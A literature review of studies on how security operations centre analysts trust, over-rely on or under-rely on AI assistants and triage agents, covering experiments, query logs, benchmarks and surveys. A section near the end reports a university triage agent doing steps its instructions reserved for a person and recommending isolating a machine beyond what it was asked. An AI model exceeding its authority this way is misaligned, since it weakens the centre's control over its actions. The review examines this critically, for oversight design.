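Pekaric and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress did better with a language model (a correlation of 0.86). They concluded that resilient people use such models more effectively. But the questionnaire scores in that group had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation came from differences of a point or two among ten people. On the hard tasks, the correlation was 0.26 and not statistically significant.

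*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study involving two of the researchers behind the A2C framework, did count both kinds of reliance error. In it, 34 people tried to recognise phishing emails, and 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, tried to find intrusions in network data. Everyone judged half of the cases alone and half while chatting with an assistant, so each person used the assistant for three emails or two network samples.

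| Decisions with the assistant | Phishing (102) | Intrusions (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 14 (14%) | 14 (29%) |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 (8%) | 6 (13%) |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 3 (3%) | 5 (10%) |

Over-reliance and under-reliance were both more common on the intrusion task, which was harder, but so were useful corrections. Under-reliance was more frequent than over-reliance on both tasks, partly because the assistant was wrong in only 9% of its replies about emails and 13% of those about intrusions. When the assistant was right and the participant was wrong, the participant accepted the correction 64% of the time for emails and 70% for intrusions. Tariq and colleagues do not report the matching figure for self-reliance, which is how often participants kept a correct answer when the assistant's advice was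 wrong.

In the phishing task, the odds that people accepted an answer were nearly five times as high when the assistant stated it definitely as when it hedged. As a result, confident errors did more harm, and people ignored some correct answers that the assistant had hedged.

The comparison between the tasks has several weaknesses. The phishing assistant ran on Llama 2 and the intrusion assistant on GPT-4, both now old models. The two tasks also had different kinds of participants. In the intrusion task, all participants worked alone first and then with the assistant, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

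Pekaric and colleagues graded their tasks by difficulty, and Tariq and colleagues chose tasks that differed in complexity and familiarity, but neither study varied the stakes. Bono weighted malicious emails more heavily, but used the same weights for everyone. None of these experiments can therefore show whether security analysts check an assistant more carefully when an error would do more harm.

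### Explanations and source labels

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation for an AI's recommendations with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave its reasons in two or three sentences. The third, called counterfactual, showed what would have changed the verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a threat list. The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and gave written reasons on request.

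| Explanation | Right decisions | Trust score, out of 100 | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 54 | 18.4 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 63 | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 71 | 21.2 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 78 | 19.1 |

The third column, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", is a questionnaire score that rises as people trust the AI more. She does not report how often the AI was wrong, so a score of 78 could be too high or too low. Trust and accuracy rose together, perhaps because better explanations helped people recognise good advice. But if the AI was usually right, explanations that merely persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same pattern.

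She also counted how often participants changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. The rate ranged from 12% with the confidence bar to 23% with the hybrid. She describes the hybrid's changes as justified, but the measure also counts changes from right to wrong. Splitting the changes by whether the recommendation was correct would have given the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues use. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation. Chowdhury and Tanvir include one in a study they have not yet run.

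The counterfactual style took longest and felt most demanding, so a centre with a long queue might reasonably prefer the hybrid. Rajhans writes that novices trusted written reasons too readily while practitioners were more hesitant, but gives no separate figures for the two groups. She calls her recommendations preliminary because of the small sample.

People may also react differently to advice just because it comes from an AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation labelled as coming from either a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often when the label said AI. Those with more security expertise disagreed less, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

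The students' ratings of bias were statistically equivalent for the AI and the human expert. Disagreement with a recommendation predicted whether students rated it as biased. Van Gerwen and colleagues conclude that people may trust AI recommendations slightly less than human ones without regarding them as openly biased.

The experiment measured whether the students agreed, not whether they were right to agree, so it can't confirm what looks like undertrust. A student who believed that national experts are usually more reliable than an unknown AI had a reason to treat the two labels differently. The finding is better evidence of how new analysts may react to an unfamiliar system than of how they will treat an assistant after a year of use. Bono's analysts, who knew the agent's accuracy from the start, became more willing to accept its "harmless" verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were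 correct.

### Early errors and lasting resistance

An analyst's first few days with an AI tool may affect how they respond to it a year later. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how trust changes over a sequence of alerts. Participants in a simulated SOC used an AI triage tool whose recommendations ranged from clearly right to misleading, and explained their decisions as they worked. Malamas and Koutras describe some participants who accepted more and more recommendations, decided faster and came to call their decisions obvious. Others, who met misleading recommendations early, kept verifying everything and frequently overrode the tool, even after it had improved.

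They attribute the difference to early experience. They write that a run of correct recommendations led to near-automatic acceptance, while early errors led to resistance that later successes hardly reduced. If that is right, the first week with a new assistant could determine how analysts treat it for months, and a centre should choose the assistant's first tasks carefully.

The experiment gives little support for that explanation. Malamas and Koutras report no sample size or statistical tests. More seriously, all participants saw the same alerts and recommendations in the same order, so the early errors were the same for everyone and cannot explain why only some became sceptical. Those participants may have been sceptical already, and so more likely to notice the early errors.

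A better test would randomly assign participants to see the tool's errors early or late. Both groups would see the same 40 recommendations, four of them wrong, with the errors at the beginning for one group and near the end for the other. After all 40, both groups would have seen the tool succeed 90% of the time and should trust it equally, unless they have reason to think that it has changed. If the first group still overrides the tool more often, early errors have a lasting effect beyond the information they provide, though this difference would not show which group was better calibrated.

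Malamas and Koutras also write that participants accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily. Everyone saw the same recommendations, so the confident wording may have appeared on easier alerts. The finding is still plausible because Tariq and colleagues observed a similar effect of definite wording.

### Which studies measure overtrust, undertrust and productivity

The evidence from these experiments is about over-reliance and under-reliance. None of them directly measures overtrust or undertrust by comparing how reliable people think an assistant is with how reliable it is. Bono came closest by telling analysts the agent's accuracy, but he did not report whether they believed him.

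Bono measured both over-reliance and under-reliance in professional analysts, with one planted error of each kind per person. Tariq and colleagues counted eight cases of over-reliance and 14 of under-reliance among non-experts. Van Gerwen and colleagues measured only a greater tendency to reject advice labelled as AI, which may or may not be undertrust. Malamas and Koutras describe both kinds of error but give no figures. Pekaric and colleagues infer over-reliance from wrong answers, but did not record whether the AI had suggested those answers.

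The other experiments measured performance. Rajhans recorded accuracy, speed and general trust, but not whether people followed wrong advice. Layman and Roden measured accuracy and time with a detector whose reliability participants had to guess. Bono's figure of 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute also measures productivity, and most of the increase comes from emails that no analyst would open.

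## What analysts delegate in working security centres, and how reliable the AI is

In experiments, researchers decide which tasks people do with an AI. Analysts at work have more choice, so records of their requests to an assistant show what they are willing to delegate. Calibration also depends on how reliable the AI is on each task, and evidence about that comes mostly from benchmarks, which involve no analysts.

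### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 by 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The analysts volunteered for the trial, and 24 of them worked in Tier 1. They were based in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data.

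| Task | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Explaining, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 11% |
| Understanding tools and software | 5% |
| Files and malware | 5% |
| Attacks and threat intelligence | 5% |
| Alerts and logs | 1% |

The largest group of queries concerned commands, the typed instructions that make a computer run a program. Attackers use them too, often in hard-to-read forms, and the analysts' most common question was some version of "what does this do". Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used software to sort ten months of queries by topic and found that about 40% were about understanding complex strings of text. Their data appear to come from the same trial, so their result supports the classification but doesn't show that analysts elsewhere behave the same way.

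Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among queries about commands, the share was 3%, and seven analysts made all of those requests.

Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, which would be 19% of the total, although Singh and colleagues report 17%. Ten others used the model moderately, and the remaining 34 used it much less. The most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

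Daily queries rose from fewer than ten in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. The number of analysts using the model each month rose from 4 to a peak of 25, so even at the peak 20 of the 45 analysts did not use it. Most of the growth in queries came from 11 people, so it is weak evidence of how far the typical analyst trusted the model.

Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within a month or two. Nine of them had shown no sign of frustration, and one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. Two other analysts encountered apparent errors but kept using the model for months. This is weak evidence against the idea that early errors usually make people stop using an AI permanently, though nobody asked the analysts why they stopped.

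### Why so few analysts asked for a verdict

Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context so that they could make the decision themselves. This could be calibrated trust, because the model had no access to the internet or to the centre's systems. It could explain a command but could not determine whether an administrator ran the same one every night. An analyst who understood this would ask for the explanation but make the decision themselves.

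Undertrust would produce the same pattern. Nobody measured how accurately GPT-4 or the analysts recognised malicious commands, but if GPT-4 could have recognised 95% of them from the text alone and the analysts recognised 85%, the analysts would have done better to ask for verdicts more often.

Company rules may also explain much of it. Analysts could not submit confidential data, including data protected by contract, and a firm that monitors customers' networks presumably holds a lot of such data. They also had to open a separate browser page to use the AI. Alerts and logs made up only 1% of queries, as one would expect if analysts could not paste most of them in.

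Analysts may still overtrust the model, because it often gave assessments they had not requested. Its replies to questions about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many also described risks and recommended next steps. The 4% counts only requests for verdicts, and analysts probably received many more verdicts than they requested. CSIRO describes most of the queries as routine and low-risk. That is true of correcting grammar, but an analyst who accepts a wrong explanation of a command may close the alert for a real attack.

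The logs can't show which of these explanations is right. They contain the questions and answers, but the researchers did not grade the answers, and the logs don't record whether analysts followed them. To find out, researchers would have to grade a sample of answers, match them to the analysts' final decisions and ask the analysts how often they expected the model to be right. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data that will compare analysts' experiences with the logs.

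### Assistants with access to a centre's own data

In later field studies, assistants had the access that GPT-4 lacked at eSentire. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes how two graduate students spent six months in a company's SOC. The students did the analysts' work for part of that time, then built tools with the analysts. One tool investigated the root causes of incidents, another found machines whose monitoring software had stopped reporting, and a third wrote searches in the log system's query language.

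The third tool is some evidence that restrictions limit what analysts delegate. The log system's vendor offered a similar tool, but it had little access to the company's data. After the students gave their version internal documents, the analysts asked for a way to add details from alerts. They were willing to give the assistant more of the work once it had the context to do it.

They still made the decisions themselves. The tool for finding silent machines could collect the data and draft an email to each machine's owner, but a person had to approve the email before it went out.

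The analysts' trust also depended partly on who supported the project. Early on, the students could often get their plans approved by copying in a respected employee who backed it. Such support may get a tool adopted, but it is not evidence of how often the tool is right. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues do not report how accurate the tools were or how often analysts overrode them.

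In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent that investigates tickets in a university's security operations centre. It searches logs, looks up addresses and writes a report with a verdict for an analyst to check. The researchers worked through eight real tickets with and without the agent and report that it saved about 40% of the time.

The time saved depended heavily on which method the testers used first. The agent saved 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand and 4% on the four they first did with the agent, because the second attempt always benefited from the first. A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%. However, this figure comes from only four tickets per method, and the testers had built the agent themselves.

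In one case, an analyst's check corrected the agent's mistake. An alert warned of an attack on a web server's database. The agent judged it malicious, based on the alert's label and the outside address's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server and blocking the address. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic itself, the agent found a request for an ordinary image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", and it changed its verdict. If the agent had been able to act alone, it might have taken the server offline.

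*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study better suited to measuring reliance. Analysts could use an AI companion on live alerts for four months, and the researchers kept the conversations and the tickets, so they can compare what the AI recommended with what the analyst did. They would also need the correct answer for each ticket to tell whether an analyst was right to follow a recommendation.

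### What closure and override rates leave out

Some centres already let software close alerts by itself. UnderDefense (2026), a security company, says its platform automatically closes more than 95% of investigations as false positives. This figure measures workload, and a system that closed every investigation would score 100%. If one in 1,000 of the closed cases were an attack, the platform would miss about 95 attacks in 100,000 investigations.

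Banstola and colleagues mention that AACT, a system that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close, cut the workload in a real SOC by more than 60%. *CORTEX* (2025) lists it among systems that report low false-negative rates. Such rates can understate missed attacks if a system that learns from analysts is also scored against their decisions, because closing an alert for an attack the analysts overlooked would count as correct.

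Override rates have the same weakness. Elastic, which sells security software, describes a set-up in which analysts must choose a reason whenever they close an alert. Its team compares that reason with the AI's verdict and tracks the mismatches over time. This takes little effort and is useful for finding errors that analysts notice, but a wrong verdict that the analyst accepts looks like a success. Overrides could fall because the AI has improved or because analysts have stopped checking.

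Counting reopened cases helps only if someone has a reason to reopen them, so a centre still needs to run blind checks on a sample of closed alerts, as described earlier.

### How ALERT-BENCH tests an agent

Benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the right answers. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built one called ALERT-BENCH, which works as follows:

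1. The researchers take recorded activity from a simulated company, including attacks whose every step is on record.
2. They replay it through a working log system, which raises alerts as it would in a SOC.
3. They match each alert to the record to find out whether an attack caused it, and hide the answer.
4. The agent receives one alert and a set of search tools, and decides for itself what to look up.
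5. It escalates or dismisses the alert, and the researchers compare its decision with the hidden answer.

They ran five common ways of organising an agent on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They then designed a sixth, AIDA, to correct the weaknesses they found. All six used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 | False alarms, out of 1,022 |
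|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers its own checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge | 7 | 12 |

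Of the original five approaches, the simplest missed the fewest attacks, but it still missed 40%. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70%.

### How the agents missed attacks

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved no records, so empty searches explain at most about a third of the misses. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or name. Analysts could also wrongly dismiss an alert when a badly written query returns nothing, whether they or an assistant wrote the query.

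Asking the agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without any new evidence. In the university SOC, by contrast, the agent corrected itself after an analyst told it which evidence to examine. An analyst who simply asks an assistant whether it is sure may therefore learn very little from the reply.

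The agents also dismissed alerts on little evidence. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one, although dismissal should require more evidence.

AIDA closes an alert only if it has evidence that the activity was harmless or its search was sufficiently complete. One agent investigates and gives an answer, a second challenges that answer without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system is a large improvement, but the second and third agents probably account for little of the drop in missed attacks. All 31 decisions that the third agent overturned were false alarms. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, as many as the full system.

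Better instructions may explain more of the difference. Tsegai and colleagues told the investigating agent that missed attacks cost more than false alarms and that a search that finds nothing does not prove an alert harmless. They also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated company. AIDA also did well on a second simulated company, missing one of 20 attack alerts, though that is a small sample. The underlying model matters just as much. With the same instructions and tools, the open model Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts and Llama 3.1 8B caught five.

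Ordinary agents did better on other benchmarks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent caught 461 of 475 attacks and rejected 73.4% of false positives. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all false positives and most real attacks in two sets of alerts. But each alert in that test came with the relevant recording of network traffic, whereas agents in ALERT-BENCH had to find the evidence themselves. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to the search for evidence alone.

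Some tests are too small to justify delegating anything. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a perfect score on six invented alerts, of which four appear to have been attacks. An agent that misses half of all attacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

### Why average accuracy hides missed attacks

As with the rare attacks discussed earlier, overall accuracy mainly reflects how well an agent recognises harmless alerts. The ALERT-BENCH results show how misleading that can be if a missed attack counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1:

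| Rule | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every alert | 82.0% | 2,250 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 81.8% | 1,649 |
| Direct-Prompt | 92.6% | 911 |
| Escalate if any of the five original approaches does | 86.4% | 403 |
| Escalate every alert | 18.0% | 1,022 |

Dismissing everything is slightly more accurate than Chain-of-Verification. Escalating everything is by far the least accurate, but it causes a lower loss than four of the five original approaches. Escalating whenever any of those five does is less accurate than Direct-Prompt but causes less than half the loss, because the approaches often missed different attacks. A centre that chose by accuracy would pick Direct-Prompt over this combination.

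Averages over attacks can mislead too. AIDA caught 96.9% of the 225 attack alerts, but 220 of them came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages and known flaws. It caught 217 of those and only one of the other five. One of its misses was an alert about a user gaining administrator rights, which is usually far more serious than a scan. Five alerts are too few to estimate a catch rate for attacks other than scans, which is a reason not to let the agent close those alerts alone.

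A scan also sets off many alerts, and an analyst who sees any of them can discover it, whereas the theft of administrator rights may set off only one or two. Counting each alert equally therefore gives the most weight to the attacks that are hardest to miss. *SIR-Bench* also found differences between categories, with its agent missing 0.7% of brute-force password attacks and 6% of attacks involving misconfigured systems.

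Whether an agent meets the delegation threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Of the alerts that AIDA closed, 99.3% were harmless. With the earlier review figures and a loss of $50,000 per missed attack, the threshold for closing alerts on its own is 99.975%, so AIDA falls short. On a network where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the same detection rates would make about 99.997% of its closures correct, which is above the threshold, provided the attacks resemble those in the test.

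### When an agent exceeds its authority

An agent can do a task correctly and still do something that nobody authorised. The university agent is a mild example. Under its published instructions, a person searches the logs for a device's internal address and finds out whose device it is. In a ticket that Banstola and colleagues present as a success, the agent did both itself. It was also supposed to recommend blocking the outside address if the traffic was malicious, but it recommended isolating the machine as well.

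No harm followed, and the agent may not have broken its instructions. The researchers had connected it to those data sources, so the published instructions may belong to a different version. But if they did apply, the agent twice did something on this ticket that they reserved for a person, and a test that scored only the verdict would still have given it full marks.

The example also shows that an agent's permission, meaning what the software lets it do, can differ from its authority, meaning what the centre has decided it may do. Wherever permission is wider than authority, the centre depends on the agent to follow instructions.

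Exceeding authority adds a separate risk to the delegation decision, because the possible loss is not limited to the task at hand. Suppose the agent oversteps in a share s of its tasks, with an average loss of V, and that a review would prevent this because nothing takes effect without approval. Using the earlier symbols, the delegation threshold becomes

p > 1 − (r − s × V) / ((1 − m) × L)

In the earlier example, the threshold for blocking addresses was 0.9375, so an agent that was right 95% of the time could act alone. If the agent also isolates a production server without permission once in 10,000 tasks, and each incident costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about 0.969 and the agent should no longer act alone. At one incident in 5,000 tasks, the threshold reaches 1. At any higher rate, even an agent that never blocks the wrong address should not act alone.

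Testing would require about 30,000 tasks without an incident to show that an agent oversteps less than once in 10,000 tasks. Restricting its permissions is much easier. An agent that blocks addresses doesn't need an account that can isolate servers, and without one it can't cause the $50,000 loss by isolating a server. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* worked behind a control layer that gave it read-only access to data and logged all its decisions.

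ALERT-BENCH also gives agents only search tools, so its scores give no evidence of what the agents would do with wider permissions. A centre can collect some of that evidence itself by logging every action an agent attempts, including those its permissions block.

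## What analysts say in interviews and surveys

Query logs record what analysts ask an assistant to do but not why, so researchers also interview and survey analysts. Their answers help explain why they keep some decisions for themselves, but are weaker evidence of how often they follow wrong advice, because analysts who follow it often don't notice that it was wrong.

### Which explanations analysts find useful

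Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, studied how analysts view the explanations that AI tools give for their alerts. They surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24, all with at least a year's experience in a SOC. The interviewees' preferences depended on their role:

| Tier | Interviewees | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (triage) | 9 | A short summary, any matches with known signs of attack, and a recommended action |
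| 2 (investigation) | 11 | An account of how related alerts fit together |
| 3 (threat hunting) | 4 | How the model works, how uncertain it is and how it has behaved over time |

Preferences also depended on the stage of the work. During urgent triage, interviewees skipped long explanations and rarely used charts showing how much each feature contributed to a verdict. They wanted more detail later, when they wrote a report. A confidence score alone did not satisfy them, and one manager wanted to know how the AI had arrived at the percentage. Many trusted an explanation more if it included facts about their own organisation, for example, that a user had never opened a certain file at that hour.

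Interviewees also complained that tools rarely connect alerts with each other. The interns whom Kersten and colleagues observed looked for related alerts in only about half of their investigations, so a tool that fetched them would give analysts evidence they value but often don't look for.

The explanations analysts prefer don't necessarily improve their decisions. Tier 1 analysts chose a summary with a recommended action, which is quick to read but gives them little to check. Bono's phishing agent also gave short reasons, and analysts still accepted nearly half of its wrong "harmless" verdicts.

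Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They coded interview statements by level of trust and amount of detail, then averaged the results, so the curve summarises how people talked about trust. Its peak could represent overtrust, because the researchers did not compare trust with how often an AI was right.

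### Whether a good explanation can make up for lower accuracy

Participants said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and had supporting evidence, but they were uneasy about acting on output with no explanation. One analyst thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were.

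This preference can be sensible. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time but gives no evidence, so the analyst can only accept its answers. Another is right 80% of the time but shows the relevant log entries, which let the analyst catch and correct three-quarters of its errors. The analyst is then right 95% of the time with the second assistant and 90% with the first. But if the entries only seem relevant, and the analyst catches just one error in ten, accuracy with the second assistant drops to 82%.

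Rastogi and colleagues did not record whether the advice that analysts accepted or rejected was right, so their results do not show whether analysts could tell right advice from wrong. Analysts also need to discover their errors to learn from experience, and they seldom find out that they closed an alert wrongly.

The article reports that analysts in a simulated SOC matched their trust to the model's confidence 82% of the time with the researchers' proposed display and 64% of the time with a basic one. It doesn't report how many people took part or how the researchers measured trust. Also, trust that matches the model's confidence is calibrated only if that confidence is accurate.

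### Why interviews cannot show how common a bias is

A small interview study can give only a rough estimate of how common automation bias is among analysts. If ten of 20 interviewees describe following an AI's advice too readily, the true share among all analysts could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, at 95% confidence, even if the 20 were a random sample. People who agree to take part in research on AI are unlikely to be a random sample.

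The main problem is that people cannot reliably observe this bias in themselves, and a larger sample would not solve it. To know that an assistant's advice changed a decision, an analyst would have to know what they would have decided without it. Bono could estimate the effect because he had a control group that never saw the agent's verdicts, but no interviewee can make that comparison from memory. Those who admit to following AI too readily may even be the ones most alert to the problem. The share of analysts who report the bias also doesn't show how many decisions it affects, since an analyst who reports it may show it once a year or ten times a shift.

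Interviews are more useful for learning how a bias might arise. If several analysts mention that they stop opening logs after midnight, researchers know what to look for in the records.

Literature reviews can fill this gap only if the studies they cover observed analysts. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a 2024 review by Tilbury and Flowerday, surveys what SOCs automate, from detecting and prioritising alerts to responding to incidents, and discusses automation bias and complacency among the implications. Their companion review, *Humans and Automation*, concludes that analysts should make full use of tools that perform well and be wary of inconsistent ones. It adds that clear interpretations of events can help keep analysts from neglecting good tools. This is sound advice, but it doesn't show how often analysts trust tools too much or too little.

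A later literature search suggests that little direct evidence existed. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) examined 55 peer-reviewed papers with user studies. Thirty-four used interviews and only seven used field exercises. Just 14 made it clear that all their participants worked in SOCs. The search focused on explanations and false alarms, so it may have missed some work on automation bias. But it covered papers up to 2025, so a reviewer in 2024 would have had even fewer to draw on.

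### Analysts' explanations of their own decisions

Interviewers rely on people knowing their own reasons. Moosmann and colleagues tested whether analysts can explain their triage decisions. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases based on real alerts from that centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and to write down why. They had their usual tools but could not use AI, which was not part of the centre's normal work.

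| Case | Researchers' classification | Right decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
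| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The researchers count 22 decisions that were both right and validly explained, but their results by case add up to 23. An analyst who called every case a false alarm would have been right on four of the six, so a right decision did not always require understanding the alert. A footnote describes the Windows case as a true alarm, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If so, the analysts were right in 54 decisions, or 75%.

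Some of the invalid explanations just repeated the alert's name. Several analysts complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's database of machines. Confident or experienced analysts did not necessarily give better explanations, but a sample of 12 analysts is too small to rule out a link.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often decide by intuition. The analysts may also have known more than they wrote, since they had only five minutes to investigate each case and write about it. Either way, researchers should treat analysts' stated reasons for trusting or rejecting an AI as incomplete.

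The result may also matter when analysts review an assistant's work. Analysts who recognise harmless traffic by its general appearance can agree with a correct verdict without noticing that the assistant's reason for it is wrong. They might then trust the same faulty reasoning on an alert where it leads to the wrong verdict. The experiment did not test this, but researchers could by attaching false reasons to correct verdicts.

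### Trust in some tasks and not others

Several surveys suggest that analysts have the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, or at least aim for it. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid (2025) surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Their study concerns machine-learning tools such as anomaly detectors, not language models, though they did not define "AI" for participants. Only 19% reported high trust in AI recommendations, and 34% partial trust.

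Participants trusted tools that link log entries more than tools that score the severity of an event. One participant trusted AI "for correlation, not for action", because it was good at patterns but bad at context. About 29% said their organisation limits the AI's autonomous actions to low-impact situations. This is consistent with the delegation threshold derived earlier, which is lower when an error does less harm, but the survey had no question about how organisations chose their limits.

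*Navigating Autonomy* reports interviews with 27 security experts, most of them in senior management. The experts said they assign tasks to people, to AI or to both according to the skills they believe each has, and weigh trust, the type of task, benefits and risks when deciding how much autonomy to give the AI. The interviews show which factors they consider, but not whether their beliefs about the AI's skills were correct.

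A common phrase among Boughton and Reid's participants was "AI as co-pilot", which suggests they share tasks with it. Tilbury and Flowerday's survey of 720 analysts, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), seems to point the other way. It covered two stages of incident response, and the analysts preferred tasks to be either done entirely by people or fully automated, with little desire for anything in between.

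An analyst could want software to close duplicates alone and people to make every decision about isolating servers, and still call the AI a co-pilot for the job as a whole. If analysts do want this split, many centres offer them the opposite by requiring approval for the AI's proposals, which is a middle course between automation and human control. Analysts might see approving hundreds of proposals as the worst of both, since they have to answer for the result without doing the investigation.

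### Where the 14% figure comes from

The widely repeated statistic that only 14% of security professionals let AI close alerts without a person comes from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace, which sells AI security products, surveyed more than 1,500 security chiefs, IT leaders, administrators and practitioners. *Is an AI SOC Safe to Trust?*, a page by the vendor Secure.com, attributes the statistic to a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, but the Alliance had only republished a summary of Darktrace's report.

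According to Darktrace's *Chapter 3* (2026), the part of the survey report on security operations, the question was about the level of AI autonomy in respondents' SOCs, not about closing alerts. The 14% chose "AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions", where remediation means fixing a problem or stopping an attack. A centre that lets software close thousands of alerts but requires approval to block an address might well have chosen the next level down, so the survey can't show how many centres let AI close alerts alone.

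| Role | AI acts independently | AI acts with human approval | AI only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 70% | 13% |
| Chief information security officers | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Security chiefs were twice as likely as threat analysts to report independent action by AI. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. But if the chiefs and analysts worked for different organisations, part of the gap may reflect real differences in deployment. Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying several people at each organisation.

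In a separate article, Darktrace writes that 86% do not allow AI to take "even small remediation actions" without human oversight. That figure is everyone outside the 14%, including people who were not sure, and the answer options didn't mention small actions. Darktrace also found that 89% say they have good visibility into the AI's reasoning, while 74% are limiting its autonomy until explainability improves, so at least 63% said both. Some of them may see an AI's reasoning and still find it unconvincing, or they may have answered each question without considering the other.

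Different wording and samples can produce a very different figure. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Kai in which 32% of organisations allowed automated remediation without human approval. That survey was about managing vulnerabilities, where remediation can mean installing a scheduled software update. Automating such an update is less risky than letting an AI cut off a server during an attack, so the two percentages measure different things.

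### Who answers for an AI's mistakes

For ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), the non-profit membership body for security professionals surveyed 856 members of the profession who use AI at work. It asked who is accountable at their organisation when an action recommended by AI leads to an incorrect outcome:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The human decision-maker | 50% |
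| It depends on the severity | 21% |
| Accountability is ambiguous | 10% |
| Nobody clearly owns the outcome | 8% |
| Have not encountered this | Just over 10% |

These answers describe what happens in practice, not who should be responsible. The percentages are shares of people, not organisations, although Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, writes that 50% of organisations hold the decision-maker accountable. "The human decision-maker" could mean the analyst who approved the action or the manager who decided to use the AI.

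ISC2 also infers that 89% of respondents have experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes, because only about one in ten said they had not. This figure is probably too high, because people can know their employer's rules on accountability without having seen an AI make a mistake.

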